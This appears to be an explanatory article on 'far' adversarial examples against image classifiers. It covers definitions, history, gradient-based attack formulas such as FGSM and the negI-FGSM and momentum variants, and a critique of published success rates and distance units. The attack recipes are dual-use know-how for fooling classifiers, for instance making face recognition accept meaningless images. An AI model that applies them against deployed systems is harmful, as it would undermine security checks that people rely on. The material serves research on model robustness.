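# Adversarial Examples Far from the Training Data: How They Are Found and What They Show About Decision Boundaries

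## What are adversarial examples far from the training data?

An adversarial example is an input that someone builds to make a machine-learning model fail. Researchers have mostly studied tiny changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates these ordinary adversarial examples with a picture of a panda. After a small, well-chosen change, the picture looks the same to a person, but the network no longer labels it "panda". In a far adversarial example, an attacker changes the picture so heavily that a person may see only coloured static, yet the network still labels it "panda", usually with high confidence. This reverse failure has drawn much less attention.

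*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the ordinary attack to a missed detection and the reversed attack to a false alarm, such as a face-recognition system accepting a meaningless image as an authorised user. Defending a classifier against one attack does not protect it against the other. For example, a classifier that labelled every input "panda" would be immune to ordinary adversarial examples but useless, a point that *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) makes with a constant function.

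### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, work through a toy example with four pixels and three classes. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. To score "dog", the classifier multiplies them by the weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, sums the results and adds 3.2 to get 437.9. With different weights, "cat" scores −96.8 and "ship" scores somewhere in between. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so it labels this image "dog". A deep network chains many such steps, with simple nonlinear functions between them, but it still takes in pixel values and returns one logit per class.

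A final step, softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability for a class is the model's confidence in it. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so in a ten-class problem, a logit 10 higher than each of the others gives a confidence of 99.96%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a standard classifier cannot answer "none of these".

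The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y of image x. A confidence of 67% in the right class gives a loss of about 0.4, and a confidence of 99% gives about 0.01. To train the network, an engineer computes how the loss responds to each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each pixel. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ(x, y), which has one number per pixel value. A small step along the gradient makes the model less sure of y, and a small step against it makes the model more sure. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, computes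 this one efficiently too.

### The space of all images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Each number can take 256 brightness levels, so there are about 10^7398 possible images, nearly all of which look like static. The training set has 50,000 images. The possible images make up the input space, which one can picture as a cube with 3,072 dimensions.

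The classifier divides this cube into decision regions, one for each label. The decision boundary between two regions is the set of points where the two labels' logits are equal and higher than all the others. The regions fill the whole cube, so every image of static gets a label, however far it is from the training data.

Researchers in this field often use two measures of distance. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single pixel value. Moving the toy dog from (56, 231, 24, 2) to (255, 0, 255, 0) changes its four pixels by 199, 231, 231 and 2, so the L-infinity distance is 231 and the L2 distance is about 383, out of a possible 510. The dog score rises to 921.2, while the cat score reaches only 77.6 and the ship score is lower still. This is a small-scale version of a far adversarial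 example because the image is still classified as a dog after moving across most of the space, although a person couldn't have recognised a dog in the original four pixels either.

An ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 can typically change each pixel value by up to 8/255, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The changed image is then at most 0.03 from the original in L-infinity distance and 1.7 in L2 distance. Opposite corners of the cube of possible images are 55.4 apart in L2 distance.

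### The ordinary attack and the reversed one

Let f(x) be the label the model gives to image x, and suppose this label is the correct one, y. The two attacks look for a changed image x′ as follows.

Ordinary: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Reversed: ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ δ and f(x′) = y

The ordinary attack changes the label while staying within a small distance ε of the original, whereas the reversed attack keeps the label while moving at least a large distance δ away. Nie and colleagues state both as optimisation problems over the same loss, J(x′, y), which the ordinary attacker maximises within distance ε and the reversed attacker minimises at distance δ or more.

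The symmetry is more formal than substantive. When ε is small, the distance limit more or less guarantees that the true class stays the same, so any change of label is a mistake. A large δ doesn't guarantee that the true class changes, so an unchanged label may be correct. For example, photographs of two different dogs are far apart, and the model is right to call both "dog". A distant image with the same label is a failure only if a person would no longer give it that label.

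*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2022) starts from the condition that g(x′) ≠ g(x) and f(x′) = g(x), where f is the classifier and g is an oracle, meaning a human expert or the best possible classifier. In other words, the change alters the oracle's answer, but the classifier still gives the original one. An attack usually can't consult such an oracle while it runs, so Borji instead requires a minimum distance between x and x′, set large enough that people should fail beyond it. Borji also plots accuracy against the size of the change. A sensible classifier is accurate when changes are invisible and loses accuracy as less of the picture remains. Ordinary attacks lower accuracy for small changes, whereas the reversed attack keeps it high for large ones.

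Goodfellow and colleagues would prefer that a model shown static spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, which for ten classes means about 10% each. A classifier without a "none of these" option has to rank some label first, so labeling a meaningless image "dog" is weak evidence of a fault. Doing so with 99% confidence is much stronger evidence.

The two attacks can be seen as the same attack from different starting points. Suppose a model reads a certain handwritten 8 as a 3. Reaching that image by slightly altering a correctly read 8 produces an ordinary adversarial example, while reaching it by altering a 3 until it becomes that 8 produces a reversed one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, accept that the attacks are equivalent when nothing limits the size of the change, and say the difference is in the point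 of reference. Tang and colleagues argue that the underlying defects still differ. In their toy example, a person sorts objects by features 1 and 2, while the classifier has learned to sort them by features 1 and 3, which works equally well on the training data. Changing feature 3 changes the model's answer but not the person's, while changing feature 2 changes the person's answer but not the model's. Removing the model's reliance on feature 3 would not make it use feature 2.

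### Three meanings of "far"

The formula with δ specifies only the distance from the original image, which is a weak test of being far from the training data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, in standard image datasets, the L-infinity gap between images of different classes was three to seven times the ε that researchers normally use in attacks. Real photographs of different classes are therefore already "far" from one another by the standards of ordinary attacks.

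Whether an input is far from all the training data depends on how distance is measured. Checking whether it falls outside the convex hull of the training images, the set of all their weighted averages, is a poor test. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about a hundred dimensions a new sample almost never falls inside the hull, so normal test images lie outside it as well. The distance to the hull is more informative. For CIFAR-10, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts this distance at about 27% of the hull's diameter and describes the test images as not too far out. Distance can also be measured between the network's internal activations instead of between pixels, on the theory that activations reflect content better.

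Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether a person can still recognise an image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. When they instead added random noise of exactly the same size, the photograph still showed a goldfinch. They also turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that a horse in a CIFAR-10 image was still clearly identifiable after a change of L2 length 1.2, and concluded that the direction of a change matters as much as its length.

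This is hard to fix with a better distance formula. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task. With such a distance, copying the label of an image's nearest neighbour would always classify it correctly.

An input can be far in one of these senses but not in another. The second dog photograph is far from the first, but close to the training data and easy to recognise. A pencil sketch of a dog may be unlike anything in a training set of photographs, yet a child can still name it. The minimum distance from one original that Nie and colleagues impose is therefore not enough by itself to support their conclusion that adversarial examples are spread widely through the input space. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a follow-up to the 2022 paper, Borji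 (2026) is more careful and measures distance from the original, distance from the training data and human recognition separately.

### Two meanings of "same output"

The weaker meaning is only that the label stays the same. The changed image is still in the same decision region, but its logits may be very different. For example, the toy dog at (255, 0, 255, 0) kept its label even though its dog score more than doubled.

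The stronger meaning is that both images have the same logits, and therefore the same probability for every class. This is also possible in the toy classifier. The image (64, 254, 4, 8) differs from the original dog in all four pixels, but each of its three scores is within 0.1 of the original's. Because there are four pixels and only three scores, the pixels can always change in at least one direction without changing any score.

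Jacobsen and colleagues make the distinction exact with pre-images. A pre-image is the set of all inputs that produce a given result. Inputs that produce the same activations in a hidden layer also produce the same logits, and inputs with the same logits get the same label, so the pre-image of the activations lies inside the pre-image of the logits, which lies inside the pre-image of the label.

Inputs can also be compared by confidence, a standard between matching labels and matching logits. A level set contains all inputs with exactly a given confidence for a class, and a superlevel set contains all inputs with at least that confidence. If the threshold is above one half, no other class can score higher, so the superlevel set lies inside the class's decision region. The far adversarial examples constructed by Borji and by Nie and colleagues keep the label, generally at high confidence.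 They need not keep the logits, and an attack that minimises the loss will normally change them because it raises confidence in the label.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers were worried about "rubbish class" inputs, which belong to none of a classifier's categories and should trigger none of them, long before deep learning took its current form. In December 2014, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) revived the idea for computer vision under the name "fooling images". The paper mainly used evolutionary algorithms, which mutate images at random and keep the ones that score best, to produce patterns that meant nothing to a person but that networks assigned to familiar classes with over 99% confidence. In one version the search began from pure noise, so no original image supplied a correct label.

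In 2018, two groups added an original image to the definition. In September, Tang and colleagues described an attack that changes an image's true class without changing the model's label. In November, Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" and the stricter requirement that the logits or activations be identical. The changed image typically shows something else quite clearly, such as another digit, and neither group required it to be unrecognisable. Tramèr and colleagues later required the image to be recognisable by excluding images that a person cannot label. Their definition also limits the size of the change, so an invariance-based example can be very close to its original.

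Borji's 2022 paper combined the two lines of work by starting from a real image and using gradients to reach something close to a fooling image. In 2025, Nie and colleagues published nearly the same formula for larger models, without citing any of these earlier papers from 2014, 2018 or 2022. Borji wrote in 2026 that they had arrived at it independently.

The categories overlap. A far adversarial example that looks like static could be mistaken for a fooling image by someone who didn't know what image it started from, and one that has become a clear picture of another class is also an invariance-based adversarial example.

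| Kind | Starting point | Size of change | What a person sees | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | A real input | At most ε | The original class | A different label |
| Fooling image | Often noise | No limit | Nothing meaningful | Some class, with high confidence |
| Invariance-based adversarial example | A real input | Large or small | A different class | The original label, and in the strict form the same logits |
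| Far adversarial example | A real input | At least δ | Often nothing recognisable | The original label, usually with high confidence |

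## How do gradient-based attacks find them?

The reversed attack looks for an image x′ with the lowest loss J(x′, y) among images at least δ away from x. No formula gives this image directly for a deep network, so researchers search for it by following gradients. Their methods are ordinary attacks with a plus sign changed to a minus, so this section starts with the ordinary versions.

### One step up the loss

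Close to an image x, the loss is roughly a linear function of the pixel values. If an attacker adds a small change r to the image, then

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ_i r_i · ∂J/∂x_i

Here r_i is the change in pixel value i, and ∂J/∂x_i is the gradient's entry for that pixel value. An ordinary attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the best choice is to change every one by exactly ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

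x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function turns positive numbers into +1 and negative numbers into −1, and leaves zero unchanged. The change to each pixel is small, but all the changes push the loss in the same direction. For a linear score with n weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the step shifts the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity distance stays at ε. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM caused a simple softmax classifier to make errors on 99.9% of altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

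If the limit applies to the L2 distance, the best change points along the gradient itself. The fast gradient method (FGM) divides the gradient by its own L2 length, which gives a direction of length 1, and multiplies the result by ε:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ(x, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂

FGM changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, so some pixels change much more than others. Its step is also far shorter than a sign step with the same ε. At ε = 0.01, an FGM step has an L2 length of 0.01, while a sign step changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and has an L2 length of 0.55. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) puts the two on a similar scale by multiplying the L-infinity limit by the square root of the number of pixel values to get the limit for L2 attacks.

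### Many small steps

The linear approximation gets worse as the image moves away from x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated FGSM with a small step size α and recomputed the gradient after every step. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), also known as the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, x_{n+1} = clip_{x,ε}{ x_n + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_n, y)) }

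Here x_n is the image after n steps. The clip function moves a pixel value back if it is more than ε from the original or outside the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level out of 255 and took slightly more than ε steps, enough for the image to reach the edge of the permitted range. Other researchers choose the number of steps N first and set α = ε/N. They can then omit the ε limit from the clip function, because N steps of ε/N cannot change a pixel by more than ε.

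Iteration matters most when the change is large. Dong and colleagues attacked the image classifier Inception v3 with changes of 1 to 40 brightness levels. As the changes grew, I-FGSM soon succeeded on every image, whereas the success rate of one-step FGSM fell at the larger sizes. Dong and colleagues attribute this fall to the assumption that the decision boundary is linear.

A classifier whose input is a single pixel shows how one long step can go wrong. Suppose the score for the correct label is s(x) = 4x − x², and the classifier chooses that label when the score is positive, which is when x is between 0 and 4. At x = 0.5, the score is 1.75 and its slope is 3. If the slope stayed at 3, increasing x by 4 would raise the score to 13.75. But the score at x = 4.5 is actually −2.25, so a step meant to raise the score makes the classifier reject the correct label. Short steps avoid this mistake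 because the slope is recalculated after each one.

Nie and colleagues rule out one-step methods for far adversarial examples for these reasons. Their conclusion may be too strong for simple images, since most digits in Borji's 2022 experiments kept their correct label after a single step, even when the changes were very large.

### Stepping down the loss

Kurakin and colleagues also wanted to make a network give one particular wrong answer, such as "airplane" for a dog. For this they took the loss for the wanted class and stepped down it, which only requires a minus sign in front of α. In 2022 Borji pointed out that a far adversarial example is the result of the same attack when the wanted class is the correct one. The attack, which Borji named NKE after the "new kind of adversarial example", is:

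x₀ = x, x_{n+1} = clip_{x,ε}{ x_n − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x_n, y)) }

Borji ran it for one, three and five steps. The step size is ε, so the first step moves each pixel as far as the clip function allows. Later steps change a pixel only if its gradient changes sign, and then they move it back to its original value or on to the opposite limit. When ε is 0.9 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first step turns a mid-grey pixel black or white.

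This algorithm doesn't quite match Borji's definition, which requires a minimum distance, because the clip function sets a maximum. The same function keeps ordinary adversarial examples close to their originals. Borji dealt with the mismatch by trying larger and larger values of ε and noting where the images became unrecognisable.

Nie and colleagues removed the clip function and took many short steps. Their negative iterative fast gradient sign method (negI-FGSM) is I-FGSM with the sign reversed:

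x_{n+1} = x_n − α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_n, y))

The negative iterative fast gradient method (negI-FGM) does the same with FGM's normalised step:

x_{n+1} = x_n − α · ∇ₓJ(x_n, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_n, y)‖₂

Both attacks start from the real image, x₀ = x. The step size can be any small number, or δ/N if the attacker fixes the number of steps, N, in advance. Nie and colleagues tested values of δ from 8 to 80 brightness levels and ran the attacks for 50 to 400 steps. In their main comparison, with δ = 80 and 250 steps, the δ/N rule gives a step of about a third of a brightness level.

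### A worked example

A logistic classifier, the two-class version of softmax, is simple enough to work through by hand. It computes a score s = w·x + b and assigns the first class a confidence of p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0 and x = (1, 1, 1), the score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the confidence is 0.82.

The loss for the first class is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the input is −(1 − p)w. At the start, 1 − p is 0.18, so the gradient is (−0.36, 0.18, −0.09), with signs (−1, +1, −1). A negI-FGSM step with α = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 times these signs and moves the input to (1.1, 0.9, 1.1). The score rises by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. The weights are constant, so the signs are too, and each later step changes the input by the same amounts.

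| Steps taken | Input | Score | Confidence | L2 length of the gradient | L2 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.418 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.1, 0.9, 1.1) | 1.85 | 0.864 | 0.311 | 0.17 |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 3.25 | 0.963 | 0.086 | 0.87 |
| 10 | (2, 0, 2) | 5 | 0.993 | 0.015 | 1.73 |

The gradient shrinks to about 1/27 of its original length, but the tenth step is as long as the first. If the attacker continued, each step would move the input just as far, and the confidence would slowly approach 1. The L2 version, negI-FGM, follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. Ten steps of 0.1 would take the input to about (1.87, 0.56, 1.22), at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from its starting point, with a confidence of 0.978.

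For a linear classifier like this one, a single step of size 1 would also have reached (2, 0, 2). Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression.

### Why the image keeps moving

The loss does not include the original image, so minimising it does not require moving away from that image. A photograph that a network already classifies with 99.99% confidence has almost the lowest possible loss, so a minimiser could stop there. The attacks still move the image because they discard the gradient's length, however small it is.

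Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the gradient for a network with any number of classes. In terms of the logits z_i and the probabilities p_i, it is

∇ₓJ(x, y) = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

As the confidence p_y approaches 1, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities approach 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Plain gradient descent, which subtracts α∇ₓJ without normalising it, would then take very small steps. In the logistic example, ten plain steps with α = 0.1 cover an L2 distance of only 0.31, and reaching a confidence of 0.993 would take about 280. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant of FGSM, the fast gradient value method, that also uses the unnormalised gradient. A reversed version of it would hardly change a confidently classified photograph.

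Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that taking the sign of the gradient amounts to dividing each entry by its own absolute value, which enlarges smaller entries more. This counts as a flaw in optimisation theory, and they point out that sign steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, where any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. The flaw is useful for a far attack, because a method that converged quickly to the nearest point of low loss would stop close to the original photograph.

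The steps stop if the computed gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero. In theory softmax never gives a confidence of exactly 1, but in standard 32-bit arithmetic the confidence rounds to 1 once the correct logit leads the others by about 17. The first term of the gradient then disappears, so a step can still lower the other logits but raises the correct one only incidentally. If the lead is so large that the other probabilities also round to zero, the whole gradient is zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure of many ordinary attacks to these rounding errors, whose size depends on the gap between the two highest logits.

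This happens with real networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested ordinary attacks on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The first gradient was exactly zero on all 500 filled-in bubbles for a small convolutional network, and on all 500 filled-in and all 500 empty bubbles for a larger network, ResNet-20. The reported average confidence in these cases was 1.0.

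On images like these, negI-FGSM would never leave the starting point. The label would stay the same, so a researcher who counted unchanged labels without measuring distances would record a perfect success rate.

The attacker can restore the gradient by dividing all the logits by a constant before computing the loss, because this lowers the model's confidence. The label stays the same. Croce and Hein found that this made an ordinary attack much more effective on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value.

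### Momentum

A search that uses only the current gradient can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby but higher than in some other place. It can also waste steps by going back and forth. Dong and colleagues dealt with this in ordinary attacks by adding momentum, a running total of past gradients:

g₀ = 0, g_{n+1} = μ · g_n + ∇ₓJ(x_n, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_n, y)‖₁

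The L1 length ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Nie and colleagues use the same running total and subtract it. The negative momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (negMI-FGSM) steps according to its signs:

x_{n+1} = x_n − α · sign(g_{n+1})

The L2 version, negMI-FGM, steps along the total itself, scaled to length 1:

x_{n+1} = x_n − α · g_{n+1} / ‖g_{n+1}‖₂

Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel alternates between 0.3 and −0.2. Without momentum, the pixel moves back and forth by α and is back where it started after four steps. With μ = 0.8, the running total is 0.3, then 0.04, then 0.33, then 0.07. The total stays positive, so the pixel takes all four steps in the same direction.

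Dong and colleagues normalise each gradient because they noticed that its size varied a lot between steps. In a far attack, the gradient shrinks as confidence rises, by a factor of 27 even in the small logistic example. Without normalisation, the first few gradients would outweigh all the later ones.

The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose their influence. With μ = 0, only the current gradient counts, and negMI-FGSM is the same as negI-FGSM. With μ = 0.8, the value in most of Nie and colleagues' experiments, a gradient from ten steps ago has 11% of the weight of the current one. With μ = 1, every gradient counts equally. Above 1, the oldest gradients count most, so the attack follows directions that suited an earlier version of the image. At 1.4, the largest value that Nie and colleagues tried, a gradient from ten steps ago has 29 times the weight of the current one. Both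 momentum attacks worked best on the source model with μ = 1.

Dong and colleagues compared successive steps in ordinary attacks and in attacks with momentum, and found that the direction was steadier with momentum. They suggest that the steadier direction also makes the total L2 change larger, which would make sense if fewer steps cancel out.

### How far the image travels

In an ordinary attack, the step size ε/N guarantees that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value. Nie and colleagues' step size δ/N sets a maximum of δ in the same way, but their problem calls for a minimum.

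A pixel moves the full δ only if its gradient has the same sign at all N steps. The logistic example meets this condition because its weights are constant, so ten steps of 0.1 give an L-infinity distance of exactly 1. The gradient of the one-pixel classifier with the score 4x − x² changes sign at x = 2, where the score peaks. With δ = 4 and ten steps of 0.4, a pixel that starts at 0.5 reaches 2.1 after four steps, then alternates between 1.7 and 2.1 and finishes at 2.1. The label is correct and the confidence is 0.98, but the pixel has moved only 1.6 instead of 4.

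The L2 attacks have the same weakness. Their N steps add up to a distance of δ only if they all point in the same direction. If each step were at right angles to all the others, the distance would be δ/√N, or about 5 for a δ of 80 and 250 steps.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that δ/N does not ensure the distance, but say this doesn't matter if δ is large enough to make the image look substantially different. They also offer a stricter rule, under which the attack continues until the distance reaches δ. In the one-pixel example, that attack would never end. For real images, the stricter rule is easy to satisfy under the L-infinity distance, because only one pixel value has to move by δ.

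It is hard to tell how much the images in these experiments changed. Nie and colleagues report peak signal-to-noise ratios of 6.0 to 7.3 decibels, a measure of similarity based on the average squared change. On a scale of 0 to 255, this means typical changes of 110 to 130 brightness levels, but steps of δ/N could have produced changes of at most 80. Either the steps were longer or the ratio was calculated on a different pixel scale.

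In 2026 Borji made the minimum distance part of the algorithm, with an outward projection after every step:

x_{n+1} = Π[ clip_{[0,1]}( x_n − α · g_n ) ]

Here g_n is the gradient in any of the forms above, with or without momentum. The clip function now just limits pixel values to between 0 and 1. The projection Π leaves the image unchanged if its L2 distance from the original is at least ε_l, the minimum chosen by the attacker. If the image is closer, Π pushes it straight outwards to that distance. The new image is then x + ε_l · r/‖r‖₂, where r is the clipped image minus the original x.

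In negI-FGSM, the confidence rises from the start, and the distance grows as a by-product. With the projection, the first small step only picks a direction, and Π immediately stretches that step to the full distance ε_l. Borji's main experiments run for 60 steps, so the attack uses the other 59 to search for a low loss far from the original.

The projection can also reveal a failure that goes unnoticed with the simpler methods. In the one-pixel example with a minimum distance of 4, the projection puts the pixel at 4.5, where the label is wrong. Whenever a later step moves the pixel towards the correct region, the projection pushes it back to 4.5. The attack fails, which is the correct result because no input with the correct label is more than 3.5 from the start.

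Images can end up much farther from their originals than the minimum distance. On CIFAR-10, a minimum of 16 produced images about 16 away. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, a minimum of 30 produced images about 61 away.

Attack methods are easier to compare when they move images the same distance. Borji ran four variants on a CIFAR-10 network, using sign or L2 steps, with or without momentum. At the same setting, with no fixed distance, the resulting images were between 8 and 28 from the originals. When Borji projected the images to a distance of about 8, they kept the label at least 99.5% of the time for every variant. Borji concludes that the variants differ mainly in how far they move an image, and that the differences in success reported by Nie and colleagues largely vanish at equal distance.

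This test can't support that conclusion, because all four variants were close to 100%, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. Nie and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratios also suggest the opposite for most of their models, since momentum moved the images further from the originals and the models still kept more of the labels.

A different solution is to put the distance into the quantity that the attack minimises. In 2022 Borji proposed, but did not test, a reversed form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, an ordinary attack that balances the size of the change against its effect on the model. The reversed version minimises

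J(x + r, y) − c · ‖r‖₂

where r is the change to the image and c is a positive number that sets how much distance is worth. All pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Moving outwards now lowers the objective directly, so the attack doesn't depend on throwing away the length of the gradient. While the model is very confident, the loss hardly changes and the distance term dominates. The image moves away until the loss rises fast enough to cancel the gain from more distance, or until the pixels reach their limits. A larger c therefore accepts a lower confidence in return for a greater distance, whereas negI-FGSM raises the confidence wherever it can. Methods that move along a level set avoid this trade-off by holding the confidence constant.

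## How often do the attacks succeed, and do other models agree?

Nie and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used four convolutional networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) and kept only photographs that all four labelled correctly. Each attack followed the gradients of one network, the source model. White-box success is the share of changed images to which the source model still gives the original label. Black-box success is the same share for a network whose gradients the attack did not use.

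Both rates start at 100% because every network labels every unchanged photograph correctly. The rates therefore mean little without knowing how far the images moved.

### Success on the source model

In the main comparison, the size δ was 80 brightness levels and each attack took 250 steps. The momentum versions used a decay factor of 0.8. The source models kept the original label on these percentages of images:

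| Source model | negI-FGSM | negMI-FGSM | negI-FGM | negMI-FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 80.6 | 91.7 | 64.8 | 87.0 |
| Inception v4 | 90.7 | 92.6 | 81.5 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 63.9 | 78.1 | 43.5 | 65.7 |

Momentum raised the success rate on every network, by 1 to 22 percentage points. Average confidence was between 86% and 96% in fifteen of the sixteen cases. The exception was negI-FGM on Inception-ResNet v2, which had the lowest success rate and an average confidence of 67%.

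Fifteen of the sixteen percentages match a whole number divided by 108 (87 out of 108 is 80.6%, for example). With 1,000 images, only about one percentage in nine would do so by chance. The table may therefore come from a run with 108 images, although the paper's counts of images by confidence go up to 1,000. If so, a rate near 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the smallest gains from momentum could be noise.

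Success depended heavily on the settings. On Inception v3, all four attacks succeeded in keeping nearly every label when δ was below 16, but success fell as δ grew. One photograph of a dog kept its label at a δ of 40, but the model labeled it "bib" at 55 and "spider web" at 80. Nie and colleagues explain that the further an image moves, the more likely it is to cross a decision boundary.

Taking more steps, each of length δ/N and therefore shorter, fixed much of the problem. After 100 steps at δ = 80, Inception v3 labelled the dog "tray" and an owl "fence", and it gave many of its wrong labels with high confidence. Going from 250 to 400 steps raised success from 81% to 97% for negI-FGSM and from 65% to 92% for negI-FGM. Success for negMI-FGSM, the momentum version of negI-FGSM, stayed at about 92%, so negI-FGSM overtook it. Momentum's advantage in the table is therefore partly due to stopping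 at 250 steps.

The decay factor μ also mattered. With μ = 1, both momentum attacks reached 99% in 250 steps. With μ = 1.4, negMI-FGSM still reached 95%, but negMI-FGM fell to 51%. Since other settings succeed on nearly all the images, most failures in the table happened because the search missed a suitable image, not because none existed.

### How far did the ImageNet images move?

A size of 80 brightness levels doesn't fit the peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) that Nie and colleagues report. The formula for this ratio is

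PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS)

RMS (root mean square) change is the square root of the average squared change, measured in brightness levels. Changes of at most 80 levels would give a ratio of at least 10.1 decibels, which is higher than the reported 6.0 to 7.3.

The stated size makes even less sense for the two L2 attacks if taken literally. An Inception v3 image has 299 by 299 pixels with three color values each, or 268,203 values in total. An L2 distance of 80 levels spread evenly over these values changes each by 0.15 of a level, which is invisible and gives a ratio of about 64 decibels. Nie and colleagues presumably multiplied δ by the square root of the number of values, as Dong and colleagues do for ordinary attacks. That would bring the limit back to an RMS change of 80 levels and a ratio of 10.1 decibels.

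The paper does not explain the mismatch, but mixing up units could have caused it. Inception networks take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, so *attack.py*, a public script for ordinary attacks on Inception v3, multiplies the attack size by 2/255 before using it. Nie and colleagues could have mixed up the units in either of two places.

They may have attacked the images as described but computed the PSNR on the −1 to 1 scale with a peak value of 1 instead of 2, the full range. This would make every ratio 6 decibels too low. The true changes would then have been 55 to 64 levels, comfortably within the limit.

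The other possibility is that they applied δ = 80 on the −1 to 1 scale without converting it. A size of 80 would then equal 10,200 brightness levels, and each of the 250 steps would cover about 41 levels. Many pixel values would go beyond black or white. If every pixel ended up at one of these extremes at random, and the original brightness values were evenly spread, the ratio would be about 4.8 decibels. The reported ratios are a little higher, as one would expect if many but not all pixels reached an extreme.

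The pattern of failures favours this second explanation. In the stated units, each step of a 100-step attack changes a pixel by 0.8 of a level, always in the direction that should raise confidence in a label that is already correct. Steps that small should rarely lose the label, yet Inception v3 got many images wrong at 100 steps. If the steps were instead 102 levels, they would easily overshoot, and taking 400 steps of 25 levels should reduce the failures, as it did. The images' structural similarity to their originals was also below 0.01, on a score that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones, which fits very large changes better than moderate ones.

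The question remains open, so until someone reruns the original code, δ is best used to rank attacks by size, not to measure them in brightness levels. If the second explanation is right and the networks received pixel values outside the valid range, some of the successful attacks used inputs that were not valid images.

### The same test at known distances

Borji repeated the experiment in 2026 with an attack that keeps every pixel value valid and enforces a minimum distance from the original. Borji tested two networks on each of three datasets. The MNIST networks were a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions. The CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-18 and VGG-11, both convolutional. For ImageNet, Borji tested ResNet-152 and VGG-16 and used photographs from Imagenette, a subset with ten of the 1,000 classes.

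White-box attacks succeeded about 100% of the time on all three datasets, with confidence close to 1. Changing the distance or varying the decay factor between 0 and 1 made no difference. Ten steps were enough, but five lowered success on CIFAR-10 to 87.5%. In the later experiments, Borji used only images that had kept their label, which guarantees a white-box rate of 100%, but the 87.5% indicates that this first test also counted failures.

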